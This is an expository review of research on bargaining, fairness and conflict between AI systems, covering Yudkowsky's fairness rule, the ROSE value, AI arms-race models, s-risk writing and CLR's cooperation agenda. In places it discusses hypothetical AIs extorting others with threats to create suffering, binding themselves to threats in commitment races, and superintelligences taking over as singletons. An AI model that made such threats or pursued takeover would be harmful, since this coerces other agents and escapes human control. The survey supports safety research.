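Honest players can still disagree about what is fair. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents an idea from a MIRI workshop. Two programs play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. One program offers to cooperate three times and defect once if the other always cooperates, which would give it 14 and the other 9. The other program gets more by accepting than it would if both always defected, but if it accepts, programs that can read its code will never offer it anything better.

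Always refusing has a drawback too, because the other program may sincerely believe that a somewhat unequal deal is fair. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than you think is fair for them. If you think 12 each is fair and the other program thinks it should get 13 and you should get 11, you might settle for 10 while it gets 11. Both of you get more than 8, and the other program gains nothing by asking for more than 12.

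The rule gives an answer to the ultimatum game over $10, where a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. Suppose B thinks $5 each is fair and A offers $4. If B accepts with probability 5/6, A expects 6 × 5/6 = $5, exactly what A would have got from a fair offer. B should therefore accept with a slightly lower probability, such as 80%. A then expects $4.80 and B expects $3.20. If A offers only $1, the acceptance probability has to be below 5/9. A never gains on average by offering less than B thinks is fair, but the two will still usually reach a deal if they sincerely disagree by only a dollar about what is fair.

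This approach does waste some value. In the war over 100 units, suppose A sincerely thinks a 60–40 split in its favor is fair, while B thinks A should get 57 and B 43. A's demand would gain it 18 units over war, but B thinks A should gain only 15. B must therefore accept with probability just under 15/18, or 5/6, so a disagreement about three units leads to war slightly more than one time in six. The AIs could avoid war by agreeing to destroy some of the resource instead, but that would still be a loss.

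In the comments, Armstrong proposed a less wasteful version, in which each player gets the share that the other considers fair for it. A would get 57 units and B would get 40, with three left over. Another commenter objected that A's payoff then depends only on B's idea of fairness, so A could lower B's share without reducing its own, out of spite or to extort something. In Yudkowsky's version, an unfair agent loses at least a little. He worried about a population in which a few agents accept unfair deals. If agents lose nothing against everyone else by demanding too much, each has a reason to change its idea of fairness to exploit those few.

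Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of a fair division and asks how to use it, acknowledging that utilities have no common scale on which to divide them equally. He also warns that an unfair offer must leave the other side worse off even after counting its alternatives. For example, selling half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't deter a buyer who can get the other half next door on the same terms.

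### Threats and the ROSE value

Under the Nash solution, a player gains by making disagreement worse for the other side. Suppose A builds a weapon that would lower B's expected result from war from 28 units to 8, without changing A's own. The gains from peace rise from 30 units to 50, so even if A never fires the weapon, it now gets 42 + 25 = 67 units, 10 more than before, and B gets 33.

In 2022 a researcher who posts under the name Diffractor looked for a bargaining rule that gives players less reason to do this. An existing rule called the CoCo value, for "cooperative-competitive", has a similar problem in games where the players can pay each other. Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, explains that it amounts to having each player choose a fallback strategy for when talks fail, and then dividing the gains from there. Suppose Bob has three options, and Alice can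 do nothing except pay him:

| Bob's action | Bob gets | Alice gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases himself | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Helps Alice | $6 | $12 | $18 |
| Wrecks everything | $0 | −$20 | −$20 |

Under the CoCo value, Bob picks the fallback that puts him furthest ahead of Alice, which is wrecking everything. Helping her instead would raise their total by $38. They split that gain equally, so Bob ends up with $19 and Alice with −$1. If Bob couldn't wreck anything, he would get only $14.

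The ROSE value, which Diffractor introduced in the next post in the series, is unaffected by the threat. Bob would get $10 by pleasing himself, so Alice pays him $4 to help her, plus a cent so that he prefers to. He gets about $10 and she gets about $8. In this simple kind of game, the ROSE value is the only rule that satisfies five conditions. No available gains are wasted, each player gets at least what they could guarantee alone, redundant actions make no difference, Bob never loses by having more options, and the power to destroy someone's utility has no effect on the outcome.

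Assuming that Bob will do what he likes best if talks fail, and sharing the $8 gain from there, makes the result too sensitive to small changes in his preferences, even though it might seem fairer. Suppose Bob has another option that gives him $9.99 and costs Alice $30. If its value to him rose by two cents, it would become his favourite, and his payoff from bargaining would jump from $14 to about $29. Under the ROSE value, his payoff would rise by one cent.

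If both players can act, the ROSE value averages two imaginary games. In one of them, Alice moves first. She chooses an action and pays Bob just enough to respond in the way that is best for their total instead of the way that is best for him. Let *E*₁ be the most she can keep by doing this. Bob then proposes the best joint plan overall, gives her *E*₁, and keeps the rest. In the other game, they swap roles, and Bob can keep at most *E*₂. If *T* is the highest total they can reach, Alice's ROSE value is

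(*T* + *E*₁ − *E*₂) / 2.

In the table, *T* is 18, *E*₁ is 8 and *E*₂ is 10, so Alice gets 8. A weapon that harms Bob by $20 whatever he does can't increase *E*₁, because it lowers the total and the amount Bob must end up with by $20 each.

With more than two players, the standard method of averaging over coalitions fails. In Diffractor's example of a shared house, one of the players is a bomb that needs a dollar not to explode. The method gives the bomb less than it could get by exploding, so it explodes. Diffractor's solution, random-order surplus extraction (ROSE), puts all the players in a random order and lets each extract what it can from those after it.

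A version of ROSE for bargaining problems gives A 57 units and B 43 in the original war. It averages the split where A gets the most it could demand, 72 units, with the split where B gets the most it could demand, 58 units. Once A has its weapon, A can demand more, so it gets 67 units and B gets 33. The ROSE version differs from the Nash solution when war is worse for both sides than getting nothing. If war would leave A at −10 and B at −50, the Nash solution gives A 70 units. If A makes war even worse for B, at −90, the Nash solution gives A 90. The ROSE version gives each side 50 units in both cases, because each could demand all 100 units and no more.

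Diffractor calls the rule threat-resistant rather than threat-proof. If Alice can harm Bob only when he doesn't do as she wishes, the harm no longer cancels out, and she gains from the threat. But her gain depends on how much Bob's compliance is worth to her and no longer grows with the harm she threatens, so she has no incentive to invent ever worse punishments. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE points, so players could disagree about which to choose. The rule can also disadvantage sellers. A baker who has already baked a loaf and would otherwise throw it away gets one cent for it, so the baker would need to agree on a price before buying the flour.

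### Would superintelligences avoid wasteful wars?

The argument that superintelligences would avoid war with each other is that whenever a war would destroy something, both sides would prefer some division of what they are fighting over. People often fail to find that division or don't trust each other to keep to it. Superintelligences would be better at predicting how a war would turn out, and they might be able to secure an agreement by reading each other's code or merging. Dai thinks it likely that AIs will be able to coordinate much more easily than people can.

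A deal requires the two sides to have similar estimates of their strength. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and war would destroy 30 of them. If A thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60%, A expects 63 units from war and B expects 42. No deal can give both sides that much, since the total is more than 100. A deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to no more than about 143%. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily bring the estimates together. A may be confident because it has found a flaw in B's software, but if A proves this to B, B will fix the flaw. Political scientists have a general theory of such failures, which the Center on Long-Term Risk later applied to AI.

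The sides also need agreements that last. They could replace the war with a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of getting all 100 units, so that A expects 60 and B expects 40. But if A loses the lottery, it can still attack. B then keeps the prize only if it wins both the lottery and the war, so it expects 0.4 × 28 = 11.2 units, compared with 28 from fighting at the start. B will refuse the lottery unless something prevents A from attacking later. Merging would solve this because neither side would remain to attack the other, but only if both can verify the successor and what each side has handed over.

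Finally, they need compatible ideas of fairness, or some way to limit the damage when their ideas differ. I find this the hardest assumption to justify, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which bargaining solution an agent considers fair.

A and B could agree about every fact and read each other's code, yet still disagree about whether 57 or 60 units is fair for A. Yudkowsky's rule would limit the loss, but they would have to accept some chance of war. Either side might also gain by fixing its demand before the other does, which is how commitment races start.

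Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, concludes that people can't safely leave this problem to the AIs. He argues that bargaining between AI systems could fail catastrophically even if each system did what its developers wanted, and that the developers are better placed to coordinate on a solution than the more far-sighted systems that come after them. If so, choosing between rules like Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's matters less than getting rival developers to build in the same rule, or at least compatible ones, before their systems come into conflict.

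## The Foundational Research Institute on arms races, compromise and worst cases

Torges wanted rival AI developers to coordinate before their systems come into conflict. FRI's writers had worried about such rivals since the group's first year, but they expected the rivals to be governments. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), which he revised until 2016, Brian Tomasik argued that powerful countries would see advanced AI as a matter of national security and wouldn't leave it in private hands. He thought the US military would at some point confiscate the project from Google or Facebook, if it wasn't already secretly ahead of them. He inferred from the Manhattan Project and the Space Race that the US government could make technical breakthroughs when it tried hard enough. A private project might still escape if its AI improved too fast for anyone to react, if the developers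 stayed hidden, or if they moved to a country that protected them. The takeover he expected hasn't happened, since private companies still build the leading systems, but he set no date for it.

Tomasik thought hostility between governments would make the result worse. Hostile governments are more inclined to use AI as a weapon, and a winner with a Cold War mentality is less likely to build an AI that gives weight to the other side's values. They also have a reason to skimp on safety, since whoever finishes first might be able to take over the world. Bostrom had said that competing teams wouldn't share ideas about how to control AI. Tomasik pointed out that they wouldn't share ideas about making it more capable either, which would slow the race, and he couldn't tell which effect was larger.

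### A model of the race

For the claim about safety, Tomasik cites a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In the model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

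A team gets utility 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care whose AI works, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that µ is 2, *e* is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Two teams start at complete safety. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/2 = 0.005, and winning is worth 1 to it, so its expected payoff rises by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team cuts its safety.

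With five teams, the gain is still 0.005, but the expected loss is only 0.002 because each team would have won only one time in five. All five therefore cut their safety until *s* = 0.4, where a win is worth only 0.4 and the gain has also fallen to 0.002. The chance of disaster is then 60%. In general, with *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*en*), capped at 1.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

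| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. Surprisingly, so does more information. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it takes more risks. If everyone's capability is public and *e* is 1, the second team would drop all its precautions if that let it win. To stay ahead, the leader must then keep its safety level no higher than its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. One exception is that when capability matters little and enmity is low, the race is safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

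In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, greater transparency did lead programs to cooperate, but those programs learned how their opponents would act and could respond to it. The teams in the race learn only how strong their rivals are. An inspection that verifies a rival's precautions could therefore help, but it could also do harm if it reveals how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues also see a problem with secrecy about capability, which makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

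In this model, all the teams could have good goals and still cause a disaster, because the danger comes from their competition. The model ends when the first AI works or fails, so it covers several developers but only one AI.

### Remedies, and whether to talk about them

Tomasik listed many ways to avoid a race, including stronger international institutions, treaties with better verification, research on what causes arms races, more trade and less nationalism. If neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, he wrote, there would be no point in racing. In the model, that is the case where *e* is 0 and every team chooses complete safety. He thought the best hope might be a world government with a monopoly on military development, but he also wanted arms control that could work between existing countries. However, he quoted Ted Greenwood's 1986 judgement that no arms control agreement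 had ever held back a technology that the United States wanted and was able to develop at the time.

Even so, Tomasik wrote, "I suspect more direct MIRI-type research has higher expected value". Many people already work for world peace, so he didn't expect to find easy opportunities that everyone else had missed, though nuclear nonproliferation looked underfunded to him. He recommended international cooperation mainly for donors who didn't want to give to MIRI. He gave no estimate to support this ranking.

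He also wondered whether he should write about the subject at all. A friend had warned him that governments might take the idea of an AI arms race seriously and start one sooner, which would leave less time to work on safety. The philosopher David Chalmers had reported a discussion at the West Point military academy that made this plausible. The cadets and staff agreed that the risks of AI wouldn't lead the US government to stop research, since a foreign power would then be more likely to develop the technology first.

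Tomasik concluded that the danger of publicity was small. Powerful AI was already familiar from films, and governments can't design inspections for a technology they haven't thought about. Governments that considered the problem decades ahead would also have time to negotiate before they lost much ground. If he was wrong, he suggested, people could still promote international cooperation without giving AI as the reason.

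### Why rivals might prefer a bargain

About four months earlier, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Tomasik had argued that competitors with different values can usually do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. He imagines two groups racing to control the first general AI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so if each has a 50% chance of winning, each side's expected value is 50.

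The two sides could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. The ecologists might consider this about 60% as good as victory, so each side would be certain to get about 60% of the value of victory.

Compromise can benefit both sides even when fighting would destroy nothing, unlike in the war over 100 units, where it would destroy 30. The gain comes from giving each side what it values most. Suppose the future contains 10 planets and 10 stars. One faction wants metal for paperclips and values each planet at 3 and each star at 1. The other wants energy to run happy minds and values each star at 3 and each planet at 1. Winning everything is worth 40 to either faction, so with equal odds each expects 20. If the first takes the planets and the second takes the stars, each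 gets 30.

This gain vanishes if one side wants only paperclips, the other wants only staples, and both value every unit of steel equally, because half the steel is then worth as much to each as an even chance of all of it. An agent might even prefer to gamble if the value it places on matter grows with the square of the amount. An even chance of 10 units would then be worth 50, half of 10² = 100, while 5 units for certain would be worth only 25. Tomasik thinks agents like this are rare.

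The terms of a bargain depend on each side's power. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, they expect 80 without a deal and the welfarists expect 20. Tomasik models the possible deals with a simple curve and finds that the Nash bargaining solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. He accepts that this amounts to "might makes right" and sees no way to avoid it. A movement that is gaining power therefore has a reason to wait. Tomasik expected concern for wild animals to spread, so he didn't want to settle early for too little, much as a start-up might refuse to sell. But waiting is risky. His example is Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

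People make surprisingly few bargains, given how attractive they seem. Tomasik mentions a proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control could each give up part of their opposing spending and donate the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik didn't know of any that had done so. One possible reason is that each side believes its own dollars are more effective than the other side's.

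Enforcing the deal is the harder problem, because if the ecologists win the race, the welfarists can no longer make them keep it. Tomasik acknowledges that compromises are much harder to maintain in AI development than in a society with courts, especially once one faction has no opposition left. He calls the race a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but hopes that the many steps before its end will give the parties chances to reward cooperation. He shows that both sides would want a binding deal, but doesn't settle how they could get one.

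Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, describes a kind of compromise that needs no enforcement because the parties never meet. He starts with a game in which 20 people each choose between giving everyone else $2 and keeping $5 for themselves. If all give, each gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if all keep, each gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player earns $5 more by keeping. But if the players think alike, a player's decision to give is evidence that the others will too, and giving is better if this evidence raises the probability that each of them gives by more than about 13 percentage points. Oesterheld applies this to beings in parts of the universe that we can never reach. If we help to fulfil their values where this requires little sacrifice, he argues, those who reason as we do are more likely to do the same for ours. He thinks the idea has few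 implications for dealings on Earth, where people have better evidence about what others will do. CLR now calls the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds and, according to its *Overview* of the subject, does not currently treat it as a research priority.

### Worst cases with one AI and with several

FRI's best-known early work is about s-risks. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argue that people concerned with the far future think too much about extinction and utopia, and too little about futures full of suffering. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, proposes ways to make AI fail less terribly. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, give the fullest list of dangers. Most of the harms in these works need only one AI:

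| | Harms that one AI could cause | Harms that need several agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Althaus and Gloor** | Suffering workers and simulations | Threats between factions |
| **Gloor** | Suffering workers and simulations; cruel or slightly wrong goals | War between AIs that meet in space |
| **Sotala and Gloor** | Suffering workers and simulations; slightly wrong goals | Competition that rewards misery; extortion |

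All three works describe harm that comes from indifference. A superintelligence might build vast numbers of robots or programs to do its work, and some of them might be able to suffer. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth, including the suffering of animals, to learn how common aliens are. If it doesn't care about suffering, even a slight benefit is reason enough to do these things. Althaus and Gloor admit that each scenario may be unlikely but argue that at least one could easily happen. For example, if there were ten independent scenarios, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 40%. But these scenarios aren't independent, because most require a powerful AI that doesn't care about suffering, so the true figure could be much lower.

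Gloor also worries about near misses, in which the developers almost succeed. An AI that tries to fill the universe with happy people, but has a mistaken idea of what is good for them, could cause more suffering than one that only makes paperclips. Two of his remedies concern the design of a single AI. One is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. The other is to train early systems on harmless "dummy" goals, so that the result would be tolerable if one of them unexpectedly became superintelligent.

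Gloor's discussion of modest goals suggests that they may help when several agents bargain but make the outcome worse if a single AI takes over. Shulman had suggested building AIs that people could satisfy with few resources, since such an AI would rather make a deal than fight. Gloor considers what happens if one takes over anyway. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has little to spare for anything else, while an AI that only wants to protect a single paperclip could spend almost all its resources on simulations and other precautions, which might involve suffering. He therefore wants to steer away from AIs with modest goals, although he concedes in a footnote that they may be easier to compromise with.

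Other harms require several agents. Sotala and Gloor discuss Bostrom's example of a world in which most minds are computer copies of human brains that work all the time. If anxious minds were more productive than happy ones, competition would favour whoever used anxious ones, even if everyone preferred not to use them. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his argument depends on happiness and productivity going together.

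Creating suffering to put pressure on an AI is pointless if that AI is indifferent to suffering, so the danger arises when a ruthless agent confronts a compassionate one. Althaus and Gloor make this point in one sentence of their essay, which CLR last edited in 2019. Sotala and Gloor apply it to Gloor's own proposal for a backup goal. If an AI's backup goal were to reduce suffering, other superintelligences could create suffering to coerce it. A safeguard that looks sensible for a lone AI can therefore make matters worse when there are others, a problem that surrogate goals were later meant to solve. Sotala and Gloor recommend research on extortion in game theory and decision theory but do none of it themselves.

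Their main answer to harmful competition is to end it through a singleton. They think a superintelligence with the right values should try to become one, because it could then prevent the outcomes that competition produces but nobody wants. Tomasik similarly hopes for a world government. They and Tomasik recognize that a world of many powers can go badly wrong, but they don't explain how AIs might live in such a world for long, a question the critics say researchers neglected.

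Later writers at CLR sorted s-risks differently. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides them into side effects of pursuing large goals, deliberate harm, and natural processes. These categories don't correspond to the number of agents involved, because one sadist can do deliberate harm alone, and competition can produce misery as a side effect.

### How FRI ranked these subjects

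FRI kept a ranked list of topics it wanted people to investigate, which survives as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open Research Questions*. Suffering from controlled and uncontrolled AI comes first, with a priority of 10 out of 10. Suffering-focused ethics gets 8, AI takeoff scenarios get 6, and anthropic reasoning, which concerns what we can infer from our own existence, gets 4. International cooperation appears further down without a rating, under "Other topics", along with extraterrestrial life and the possibility of suffering in fundamental physics.

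FRI would not necessarily have given low ratings to the topics it left unrated, and conflict also comes up in the topics it did rate. In the entry on takeoff, FRI mentions arms races between powerful countries and asks whether publishing AI code would make conflict more likely. In the top entry, it calls for a finer classification of AIs that would include societies of many agents, but its main questions are about what sort of AI would create more suffering, and how much, rather than how several AIs would treat each other.

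The list also fits awkwardly with Tomasik's view that promoting compromise was among the most important projects for people who want to reduce suffering. FRI may have seen compromise more as a policy for altruists to follow than as a subject for technical research. Althaus and Gloor, for instance, urge people worried about s-risks to cooperate with those who work to prevent extinction. Another early essay, *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*, tries to quantify the benefits, but warns that its inputs are arbitrary and doesn't claim that cooperation is obviously better than other approaches.

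Gloor wrote in 2016 that FRI had at first focused too much on whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for reducing suffering, a question one can ask without modelling a second agent. FRI's writers did think about arms races, bargains and extortion years before most people in AI safety, but conflict between AIs was a side interest until the group built its 2020 research agenda around it.

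## The 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict between AI systems

Two months before FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) proposed a research programme on how to stop powerful AI systems from fighting each other. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A cooperation failure is any potentially catastrophic waste in the dealings between actors who have such AI. Examples include war, extortion and long-lasting social dilemmas, such as an arms race that both sides would rather end.

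Extortion matters most to a group that wants to prevent suffering. In CLR's 2024 plan, *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor described the group's main worry as "the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict" between AI systems. Althaus and Gloor had pointed out that a ruthless AI could threaten to create suffering to coerce a compassionate one, and CLR came to see conflict as one of the largest sources of s-risk. Clifton adds that carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, who must spend resources to inflict the harm and may face retaliation, so both sides could in principle be better off with another outcome.

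People have studied conflict for centuries, but Clifton thought AI would change three abilities that the existing theories take for granted:

- making commitments that others believe;
- modifying oneself, or building a successor;
- modelling other agents.

A rational target can usually ignore a one-off threat, because carrying it out after the target has refused would only leave the threatener worse off. But if the threatener can rewrite its own code so that it is sure to carry out the threat, and the target can read that code, the target has to take the threat seriously. The same abilities would let two AIs bind themselves to a treaty, or cooperate in program games like Tennenholtz's.

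Much of the agenda is about agent-like systems with broad goals, but Clifton points out that people assisted by powerful narrow tools could fail to cooperate in the same ways. Such people won't always act like the rational players of game theory. People often reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, and participants in an experiment by the political scientist Kai Quek went to war much more often when nobody could enforce commitments. The agenda therefore includes research on how people bargain with machines.

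Clifton was less sure than Sotala and Gloor that a single dominant actor would be safer, because scholars of international relations have found it hard to say which distributions of power are safest. He writes that such an actor seems safer at first because conflict is less likely once it is in control, and Sotala and Gloor had recommended a singleton for much the same reason. Clifton wanted to know how likely each distribution of power was, and whether policy could change it without starting an arms race.

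### Why rational parties go to war

War destroys things, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon defended three explanations of why rational parties might fight anyway, and Clifton starts from them:

- **Commitment.** The parties can't bind themselves to keep a settlement.
- **Private information.** Each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to mislead the other about them.
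- **Indivisible stakes.** They can't divide what they are fighting over or compensate the loser.

Clifton finds the third explanation less plausible than the others because of an argument by another political scientist, Robert Powell. Suppose A and B both want a territory worth 100 that they can't divide. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. A expects 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 from war, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20. If both trust a computer simulation of the war, they can run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. A then expects 60 and B expects 40, because they avoid the losses from fighting.

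However, simulated conflict has the same problems as the lottery that could replace a war between AIs: the loser may still attack, and the two sides must first agree on A's chance of winning. So it only works for parties that can make commitments and share information. When they can't, Fearon's other two explanations for war already apply.

Commitment can be a problem even if the parties can divide the territory. Suppose B is growing stronger and will have an 80% chance of winning next year. A would then expect 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 from war, so B could demand nearly everything. B would promise now to leave A 40, because it would keep 60 and expects only 20 from an immediate war. But if B can't bind itself to that promise, A does better by attacking at once. Clifton's 2022 post *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes preventive attacks of this kind.

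Now suppose that neither side is growing stronger, but B doesn't know how strong A is. B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is weak and would win 40% of the time, and a 40% chance that A is strong and would win 80% of the time. A weak A expects 20 from war and a strong A expects 60. If B offers 60, A accepts whether it is weak or strong, and B keeps 40. If B offers 20, a weak A accepts and B keeps 80, while a strong A fights and B expects 0. The low offer is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to B on average, so B makes it and accepts a 40% chance of war. A strong A would like to tell B how strong it is, but B can't rely on that claim because a weak A would make it too.

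Clifton cites a theorem by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay that gives the condition under which such parties can be sure of peace. Each side knows its own strength but not the other's. Both know the costs of war and how strength affects the chance of winning, and either may reject a settlement and fight. A weak side can pretend to be strong, so a peaceful settlement must give each side what its strongest possible version would expect from war. Such a settlement exists if and only if war is costly enough.

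For example, suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong side beats a weak one 90% of the time, and equal sides each win half the time. A strong side therefore expects to win 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% of the time. If each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins, a strong side needs at least 50 to settle, so an even split avoids war. If each would lose only 10, a strong side needs at least 60, and 100 can't be split to give both sides that much.

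Clifton points out that the theorem assumes both sides start with the same beliefs about how strong each might be and agree on how strength determines who wins. Otherwise they may have to bargain over those estimates too, or find a third party whom both trust to make them. Each side's costs are probably private as well.

### Commitment races

A party that can make commitments has a reason to make them before anyone else does. Game theorists illustrate this with Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight on. Clifton uses these payoffs:

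| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, B can only swerve and get −1 or crash and get −10, so B swerves. Each driver wants to do this first, and if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) applied this to AIs that choose actions purely by their expected consequences. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves, however unfairly those threats arose. The outcome depends on what each AI knows when it decides, so an AI can gain by binding itself before it learns what the other has done.

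In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Many years later they meet and fight an all-out war. In the earlier case where the two solutions gave A 57 and 60 of the 100 units, such commitments would have led to a war that destroyed 30 units over a difference of three.

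Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligence might make such a foolish commitment, because the race pushes AIs to commit early, when they may not yet be wise enough to see the danger. People rarely carry out devastating threats today, but an AI could make far more drastic commitments just by changing its code. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, toddlers can't bind themselves to such threats. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but in 2020 he added that they were among the most important things to think about.

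The argument depends heavily on the assumption that an AI will give in to any credible threat it learns about. If AIs were known to ignore commitments made to exploit them, they would have less reason to race. But each AI would still need to decide which commitments are exploitative, and the two AIs in the example got this wrong.

Clifton was unsure whether transparency would make these commitment races better or worse. A country that watches its rival closely can detect a doomsday device while the rival is still building it, which makes it less likely that both commit at once. But transparency also gives each country more reason to build one, because the device can only influence a rival that knows about it.

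One remedy in the agenda is a "careful commitment". Suppose A and B want a prize worth 100 and would share it equally if neither made threats. If only one commits to carrying out a threat unless it gets the whole prize, the other gives in. If both commit, they carry out their threats and each loses 450. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each commits 10% of the time and expects a payoff of 45. A careful party instead commits to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split. Any split that gives each side more than 45 is better for both than randomizing. If both commit to an even split, each gets 50 and neither carries out a threat.

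Clifton acknowledges that this is brittle. Suppose A thinks it should get 53 because of some difference in their circumstances, while B insists on an even split. Either division would give both more than 45, but each has committed to punishing the other for refusing its proposal, so each loses 450. Small differences in how they estimate each other's payoffs could have the same result. The parties could instead commit to a more flexible procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, but would then have to agree on the procedure.

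### Training agents with different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested whether this problem arises in machine learning. Clifton was one of the researchers, and so was Dafoe, by then at DeepMind. Earlier experiments on cooperation had mostly used games like the prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues also used games with several, such as this one, in which two people want to attend a concert together:

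| | Player 2 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky gives more to the player who gets less. If the players toss a coin and both follow it, their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. Each choice follows from a reasonable idea of fairness, but players who follow different ideas may both get nothing.

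Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately, as rival companies might, and then paired them. Some agents used a method that accounts for how the other player learns. Others used a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent learns the behaviour that maximizes a measure of the players' joint welfare and punishes a partner who departs from it. The measure was either the total payoff or the total minus a penalty for inequality.

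Separately trained agents typically cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game. In the games with several ways to cooperate, they did slightly worse when they had the same measure of welfare and much worse when they had different ones.

One of these games was a new version of the Coin Game. The players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, and one player gains more from these than the other. Each can also collect certain coins alone. Their combined gain is highest if they always collect the shared coins, but an inequality-averse agent will let the worse-off player take some coins alone. The table gives the scores for the tit-for-tat agents, where 0 means cooperation failed and 1 is the best possible result by one of the two measures. A flexible agent accepts both measures. It starts with one and picks again at random if it detects that its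 partner is using the other.

| | Player 2: total | Player 2: equality | Player 2: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Player 1: equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Player 1: flexible** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement led to very low scores only when player 1 aimed for the highest total payoff and player 2 aimed for equal payoffs. The likely reason is that player 2 took coins alone to reduce the inequality, and player 1 wrongly treated this as defection and punished it. With the roles reversed, the agents scored 0.92. In the original roles they scored 0.12, which rose to 0.69 when player 2 was made flexible and to 0.91 when player 1 was.

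But an agent that accepts either measure ends up following equality whenever its partner accepts only equality, so each side would prefer the other to be flexible. Stastny and colleagues prove that beyond a certain point, an agent can't do better against partners with other norms without becoming exploitable. Yudkowsky meant his rule for unfair offers to handle the same difficulty.

The agents knew each other's rewards exactly, and the researchers wrote the list of acceptable norms by hand. Two flexible agents whose lists don't overlap would still fail to cooperate. The experiments show how separate training can lead to conflict between agents that are all trying to be fair, but they are weak evidence of how often this would happen with more capable systems.

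### When would advanced AIs fight?

In 2022, Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni began a series of Center on Long-Term Risk posts with *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* They asked what would have to be true for research on conflict to be useful. The research would be redundant if AIs capable of a costly war were also capable of avoiding one, or if alignment were both necessary and sufficient to prevent conflicts that the AIs' overseers wouldn't endorse.

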